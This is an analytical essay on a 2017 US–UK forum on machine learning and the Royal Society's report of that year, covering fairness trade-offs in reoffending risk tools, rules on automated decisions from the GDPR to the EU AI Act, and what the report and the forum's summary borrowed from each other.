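Among people who would not reoffend, those in Group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in Group B. The tool applies the same rules to both groups, but Group A has more reoffenders. The tool therefore flags more people in Group A, and those it flags wrongly come from a smaller number of non-reoffenders.

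Chouldechova's general formula is:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the share of the group that reoffends, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The formula starts from the share of the whole group that the tool flags correctly, *p*(1 − FNR). Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the share it flags wrongly, and dividing by the share of non-reoffenders, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate. For Group A this is 1 × 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.4, and for Group B it is 0.25 × 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.1. If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups but *p* is not, FPR must differ unless the tool makes no false positives.

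Equalising the false positive rates would make the tool worse in another way. If it also flagged 40 per cent of the non-reoffenders in Group B, only 27 per cent of the people it flagged in that group would reoffend, against 60 per cent in Group A, so a judge could no longer take "high risk" to mean the same thing for everyone. If the tool instead kept the 60 per cent figure for both groups and lowered Group A's false positive rate to 10 per cent, it would flag only 15 per cent of Group A's reoffenders.

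The harm from the extra false positives depends on how courts use the ratings. If a high-risk rating added two years to a sentence, non-reoffenders in Group A would, by Chouldechova's calculation, serve an average of 0.6 years more than those in Group B. If the rating led instead to help with housing or addiction, the false positives would do much less harm.

The data may also be unfair. Researchers usually measure reoffending by arrests, so if police watch one group more closely, its measured rate will be too high. Berk and colleagues pointed out that a forecast based on a criminal record can reflect earlier injustice. They reviewed methods for making predictions fairer and found that improving one kind of fairness often worsened another or reduced accuracy. *Black Box Justice* (Popp, 2017), a magazine profile, reported Berk's view that citizens must decide how to balance accuracy and fairness.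 The calculations support this view because they show how much accuracy or fairness would be lost with each choice, but not which loss is worse.

### The summary's account of the trade-off

Casola discussed the same choice in the summary, but one sentence confusingly suggests that if developers make an algorithm "fair" by reducing false negatives and leaving out legally protected characteristics, courts may release more high-risk people or imprison more low-risk ones.

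A false negative here is a high-risk person whom a court releases, so reducing false negatives reduces such releases. In the invented example, a lower cut-off that flagged 70 per cent of Group A's reoffenders would miss 150 of them instead of 200. It would also flag more people who would not reoffend, so the second half of Casola's sentence is correct.

For the first half to be true, something else must increase the number of reoffenders the tool misses. Leaving out protected characteristics could do this, because some of them, such as sex, help to predict reoffending, and a tool without them may be less accurate. But if the loss of accuracy outweighed the effect of the lower cut-off, the developers would not have reduced false negatives. The sentence is therefore consistent only if the two changes are alternatives, or if false negatives fall in one group and rise by more in another. Casola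 may have meant "false positives", since a higher cut-off would reduce those and let more high-risk people go free.

Casola also asked whether it is worse to imprison a low-risk person or to release a high-risk one. Chouldechova cited estimates that a false negative costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false positive. If it costs *c* times as much, a court minimising total cost would detain anyone whose chance of reoffending is above 1/(1 + *c*). This cut-off is 28 per cent when *c* is 2.6 and 6 per cent when *c* is 15. With the 6 per cent cut-off, about 94 of every 100 people imprisoned right at the cut-off would not have reoffended.

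### Laws that already applied

According to the Royal Society post, Dixon, of the World Privacy Forum, pointed out that several laws already governed machine learning. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies to tell people which factors lowered their credit score. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from considering certain personal characteristics. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts the use of sensitive data.

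The GDPR also limits decisions that a computer makes alone. If such a decision has legal or similarly serious effects, the person can usually demand human involvement and contest the result, and has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Because the rule applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company might avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's highest court narrowed this gap in December 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. A separate EU directive, not the GDPR, covers the work of police and criminal courts.

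In the United States, people refused a bank loan had a clearer right to an explanation than defendants facing prison. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, with warnings about their limits, although its maker kept the formula secret.

Yeung, a law professor at King's College London, spoke about "algorithmic regulation". In an article with the same title, she used the term for regulation *by* algorithms, in which systems continuously collect data and use it to manage risks or change people's behaviour. A simple system might detect a violation and issue a fine automatically, while a more ambitious one predicts violations and acts before they happen. At the forum, Yeung said that wider use of machine learning could affect "constitutional values" such as transparency, accountability, privacy and equality. Her point goes further than Dixon's, because a system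 can obey every data law and still leave citizens unable to find out who made a decision about them or how to challenge it.

### Rules by sector or rules for AI

Casola used "governance" to cover codes of practice and individual behaviour as well as law. She wrote that governance can give the public enough confidence to accept new uses of a technology, as well as constraining it. Patients, for example, take new drugs partly because a regulator has checked them.

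Casola quoted the 2016 report by Stone's panel, which called attempts to regulate AI in general "misguided" because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ between fields. For example, a self-driving car's mistake can kill someone, while a poor film recommendation does little harm. The panel preferred rules for each industry, and Casola suggested that best practices for each sector might be more useful. The Royal Society report made a similar recommendation, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology (2017).

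The main argument for general rules is that sector rules leave gaps. Casola herself noted that in the United States, no fair reporting law applied to the data that digital assistants collect. Sector rules also work less well for a model that hospitals, banks and schools all use. Each regulator can check how its own sector uses the model, but only the developer can fix a fault in the model itself. This argument is much stronger now than in 2017, when most machine learning systems did a single task.

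Defining AI is less of a problem than the panel suggested, because the GDPR, a general law, regulates automated decisions without having to define AI. A law that covered only AI might miss some harmful tools, since a paper scorecard can lead to a prison sentence just as a random forest can. But general rules can also burden harmless uses, and may be written by people who know little about medicine or sentencing. The strongest case is for having sector regulators control uses while general rules cover developers and the gaps between sectors.

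### The law in 2026

The EU chose such a combination. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies across all sectors but sorts most systems by their use. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Other tools for predicting reoffending count as high risk, so their developers will have to test and document them and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until December 2027. Since August 2025 the Act has also placed duties on developers of general-purpose models.

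The UK kept regulating AI by sector. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, within their own fields. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed such a law. In 2025, Parliament loosened the limits on automated decisions in the UK's version of the GDPR.

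The United States has no general federal law on AI. The credit laws that Dixon described still apply, and some states have added their own rules. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

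No federal standard covers the risk assessment tools that state courts use. The Partnership on AI's 2019 *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* set out ten requirements that these tools should meet before any further use in courts, and found that most were unmet.

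## How was the forum connected to the Royal Society's machine learning report, and what followed?

The Royal Society had been studying machine learning for more than a year when the forum met, and it published its report twelve weeks later. There is little evidence that the forum shaped the report, although the two projects shared a chairman, several members and some staff. The report cites only two of the forum's sixteen talks, and the clearest borrowing was from the report into the forum's summary.

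### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2015 | The Royal Society starts its machine learning project |
| 31 January and 1 February 2017 | The forum meets in Washington |
| March 2017 | Jessica Montgomery describes the forum in a Royal Society blog post |
| 25 April 2017 | The Royal Society publishes its report |
| 2018 | The National Academy of Sciences publishes the forum's summary |

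The Royal Society's working group could therefore use the talks but not the summary. *Machine learning* (2017) cites the forum's web page in footnotes as it was on 22 March, so the report's text could still be changed seven weeks after the meeting. But its main conclusions were probably settled before the forum met in Washington, because the group had been collecting evidence since 2015 and the report also had to go through outside referees and the Society's council.

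Linda Casola and her colleagues, on the other hand, had plenty of time to read the report, since they were still checking web pages for the summary in mid-June 2017. The National Academy of Sciences listed the report in the summary's further reading. In her post for the Royal Society, Montgomery had promised a full account of the forum by the end of 2017, but it came out in 2018.

### The people

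Peter Donnelly, the forum's co-chair, led the Royal Society's working group of 14. The other three British members of the forum's planning committee, Zoubin Ghahramani, Nathan Griffiths and Sofia Olhede, also belonged to the working group. Griffiths is not on the forum's participant list, but it includes two other members of the working group, Sabine Hauert of Bristol and Nick Jennings of Imperial College London.

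Three of the Royal Society staff who worked on the report also attended the forum: Claire Craig, the director of science policy; Susannah Odell, a policy adviser; and Montgomery, who led the project. Montgomery also worked on the blog post and, according to the National Academy of Sciences, helped to prepare the forum's summary.

All these people came from the British side. None of the report's four outside referees is on the participant list.

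### What the report took from the forum

The Royal Society mentioned the forum three times, always in footnotes. One footnote includes it among the events through which about 500 practitioners contributed to the project. The 64 people on the participant list would make up about 13 per cent of that total.

Another cites Greg Corrado's talk on machine learning at Google for the statement that specialists often diagnose diabetic eye disease from photographs of the back of the eye. Google researchers had trained a network on 128,000 such photographs, which experts had already graded, and it diagnosed the disease about as accurately as eye doctors. The Royal Society took those results from the team's 2016 journal article, so the passage did not depend on the talk.

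The remaining footnote cites Karen Yeung's talk for the idea that privacy is a collective good as well as an individual right. The report gives the example of researchers who showed they could predict Facebook users' sexual orientation, ethnicity or politics from the things they "liked". Building such a model takes data from many people who have disclosed these facts, but a company can then use the model on someone who has not. The Royal Society thought the effects on society were hard to foresee and based no recommendation on the point.

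Yeung may also have influenced the Royal Society's promise of more work on accountability. She spoke at the forum about "constitutional values", and the Society used the same phrase in that promise without citing her. But the phrase could also have come from Roger Brownsword, a working group member who taught law at the same college and had edited a book with her.

The forum seems to have had no effect on what the report said about interpretability. The Royal Society did not cite Cynthia Rudin's talk, and warned that restricting developers to interpretable models might reduce accuracy. It presented this trade-off as a general one. The trade-off is real in image and speech recognition, where neural networks do far better than simple rules, but Rudin had found it to be very small in criminal justice, where people have most reason to demand an explanation.

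### What the summary took from the report

The strongest evidence of borrowing is a passage on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Both documents quote its article on automated decisions with the same six words left out, and both link the quotations with the phrase "if such processing is necessary". The National Academy of Sciences cited a website about the law for this passage, not the Royal Society's report, and corrected the report's expected date for the GDPR to take effect from April to May 2018.

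Other similarities are harder to trace. The forum programme printed by the National Academy of Sciences describes technologies that were "performing at noticeably below-human levels" a few years earlier but could now outperform people at some tasks. The report contains almost the same sentence. Organisers normally write a programme before the meeting, so the sentence may be older than both publications.

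The two documents also list the same six standard problems in machine learning, from classification to reinforcement learning, in the same order. Ghahramani presented these problems in Washington and belonged to both the planning committee and the working group. The shared list shows that he contributed to both projects, but not that the working group learned anything at the forum.

### Governance

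The Royal Society and Casola both preferred rules for each sector, but Casola wrote only that best practices by sector "may be more useful", while the Royal Society recommended against setting up governance structures for machine learning "per se". It gave three reasons. Machine learning algorithms are computer programs, and nobody proposes a single regulator for all programming. Most uses, such as planning a journey or running a warehouse, are uncontroversial. The difficult questions depend on the setting, and the bodies that already regulate transport, medicine or finance know those settings best.

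The report called for a new framework for governing data. A data governance body might decide, for example, whether a lender could use certain records to assess mortgage applications. If it approved the use, it would not be concerned with whether the lender chose a decision tree or a neural network.

The report's discussion of bias shows why this division may not work. An algorithm that has no information about race can often infer it from addresses, occupations and parents' birthplaces. How much it infers depends partly on the method, so a data governance body could not judge the risk from the records alone.

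### Research priorities

The Royal Society asked funders to support seven areas of research: interpretability, robustness, privacy, fairness, causality, human-machine interaction and security. It chose them because progress would ease public concerns or remove limits on the technology's use. It treated other goals, such as training systems with less data or energy, as purely technical.

Several of the seven fields match talks at the forum. Rudin spoke about interpretability, Richard Berk about criminal justice forecasts that raise questions of fairness, and Pam Dixon about privacy. Susan Murphy's trials were a way to find out what causes people to change their behaviour. No speaker had security as a main subject. The working group had its own experts in these fields, so one would expect this overlap even if the forum had never taken place.

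One of the report's examples shows how interpretability and causality are connected. A model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die rated those with asthma as low risk. Their survival rate was higher, but only because hospitals treated them more intensively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat would have given less care to the people who needed it most. The researchers found the problem because they could see how each fact about a patient affected the prediction.

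On fairness, the Royal Society wanted research into algorithms whose conclusions are demonstrably uncorrelated with characteristics such as ethnicity. This is a much stronger requirement than leaving ethnicity out of the data, and meeting it can lead to more errors. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. A tool whose ratings are uncorrelated with group must flag the same share of each, say 35 per cent. Even if it could predict exactly who will reoffend, it would miss 150 reoffenders in the first group and wrongly flag 150 people in the second.

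### What the public thought

The Royal Society commissioned the polling company Ipsos MORI to find out what people in the UK thought of machine learning, because there was little earlier evidence. The study began with a representative survey of 978 people. Only 9 per cent had heard the term "machine learning", and 3 per cent felt they knew at least a fair amount about it. But 76 per cent had heard of computers that recognise speech and answer questions, and 89 per cent knew of at least one of eight applications of machine learning.

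With a simple random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 9 per cent figure would be about two percentage points, so awareness was clearly low. Since then, chatbots have made AI familiar to most people.

Because surveys are a poor way to learn what people think about a subject they have hardly heard of, the Royal Society also held discussions in Birmingham, Huddersfield, London and Oxford. Members of the public met people from the working group and talked about uses of machine learning in fields such as health care, policing and art.

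The participants had no single view of machine learning. They judged each use by who would benefit, what the people behind it intended, whether it was necessary, and how serious a mistake would be. They wanted a person involved in important decisions, but saw no need for one in film recommendations. Their worries fell into four groups:

- Machines might cause harm, for example through a car crash or a wrong diagnosis.
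- They might replace workers, or make people lose skills such as map reading.
- Services such as social care might become less personal.
- Software might put people in the wrong category or narrow what they see and can choose.

Participants often raised the loss of jobs without prompting, which is good evidence that the concern was real. Young people generally grasped machine learning intuitively but were just as divided about it, according to an account of a November 2017 meeting by the Foundation for Science and Technology.

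The Royal Society found that participants in the discussions cared less about whether to use machine learning than about how to use it well. But they had just learned about the technology from experts, which may have made them more favourable to it than the wider public would be.

Casola also wrote that public confidence would be key to the technology's success, but her chapter on governance contains no evidence about what the public thought. She did warn about "algorithmic bubbles", a term the Royal Society had used for one of the participants' worries.

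### Advice to the UK

Unlike the forum's summary, the report makes formal recommendations, most of them to the British government, universities and research funders.

The Royal Society asked the government to publish more public records in machine-readable form, with common standards for describing where they came from. It recommended controlled access for sensitive records, as at UK Biobank, which stores volunteers' health data and lets approved researchers use it under binding conditions. It saw great value in National Health Service records if the privacy problems could be solved.

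On skills, the report recommended that schools teach the main ideas of machine learning within five years. It also called for government-funded master's courses and a share of the 1,000 extra PhD places the government had just announced. There was a clear shortage of skilled people. The drug company GSK reported that a quarter of its data science vacancies had stayed empty over the previous 18 months.

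The Royal Society also feared that companies were hiring so many academics that research would narrow to what interested business. Three members of its own working group took industry posts during the project: Yee-Whye Teh at DeepMind, Neil Lawrence at Amazon and Ghahramani at Uber. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was also a member. The group therefore had closer ties to industry than is apparent from its list of professors, though members had to declare possible conflicts of interest.

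For industry, the Royal Society recommended better advice for small firms and public funding for machine learning research in sectors such as manufacturing, energy and law. It also urged society to consider how to share the gains, but did not propose a particular tax or benefit.

The report was cautious about jobs because forecasts varied. One study found that 35 per cent of UK jobs had more than a 66 per cent chance of automation over the coming decades. Another found that machines could already do over 70 per cent of the tasks in only 10 per cent of jobs. Part of the difference comes from method, since an occupation may look easy to automate as a whole and still include tasks that machines can't do.

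Large-scale job losses have not followed so far, though researchers disagree about whether AI is making it harder for young people to find work.

### The academies' later work

The Royal Society had left the design of a data framework to a joint study with the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences. The two academies published the study in June 2017 as *Data management and use*. It proposed a set of principles, with human flourishing as the most important, and a new body to oversee how the country governs data. That November the government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, but gave it an advisory role and no power to enforce rules.

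The US–UK forum returned to AI on 11 and 12 June 2024 with a meeting in London called "Science in the Age of AI". It had a narrower focus than the 2017 meeting, covering how AI was affecting scientific research. The Royal Society had released a report with the same title two weeks earlier, and the academies later published a summary of the meeting.

In 2017 the Royal Society mostly described the benefits of machine learning for science. At the Large Hadron Collider, for example, it typically made analyses 20 to 40 per cent more sensitive, so physicists needed less data to reach a result. By 2024 the Society was also worried that scientists could not reproduce results from opaque models, and that universities could not afford the computing power that companies had.

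Participants in the 2017 forum asked whether existing safety standards would be enough for driverless cars. In 2025, the US National Academies published *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, a consensus study of systems whose failure can kill people, such as cars, aircraft and medical devices. It set out the research needed to combine machine learning with safety engineering. Thomas Dietterich, who had helped to plan the forum, contributed to the study.

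Machine learning developers usually report average accuracy on test data, while safety engineers must show that dangerous failures are extremely rare. If a model makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent tests, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. Even that holds only if the tests resemble real conditions. The Royal Society had made the same point about test data in 2017, and added that a system which keeps learning after release may no longer behave as it did in the tests.

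The two academies do not appear to have held another joint meeting on AI since 2024.
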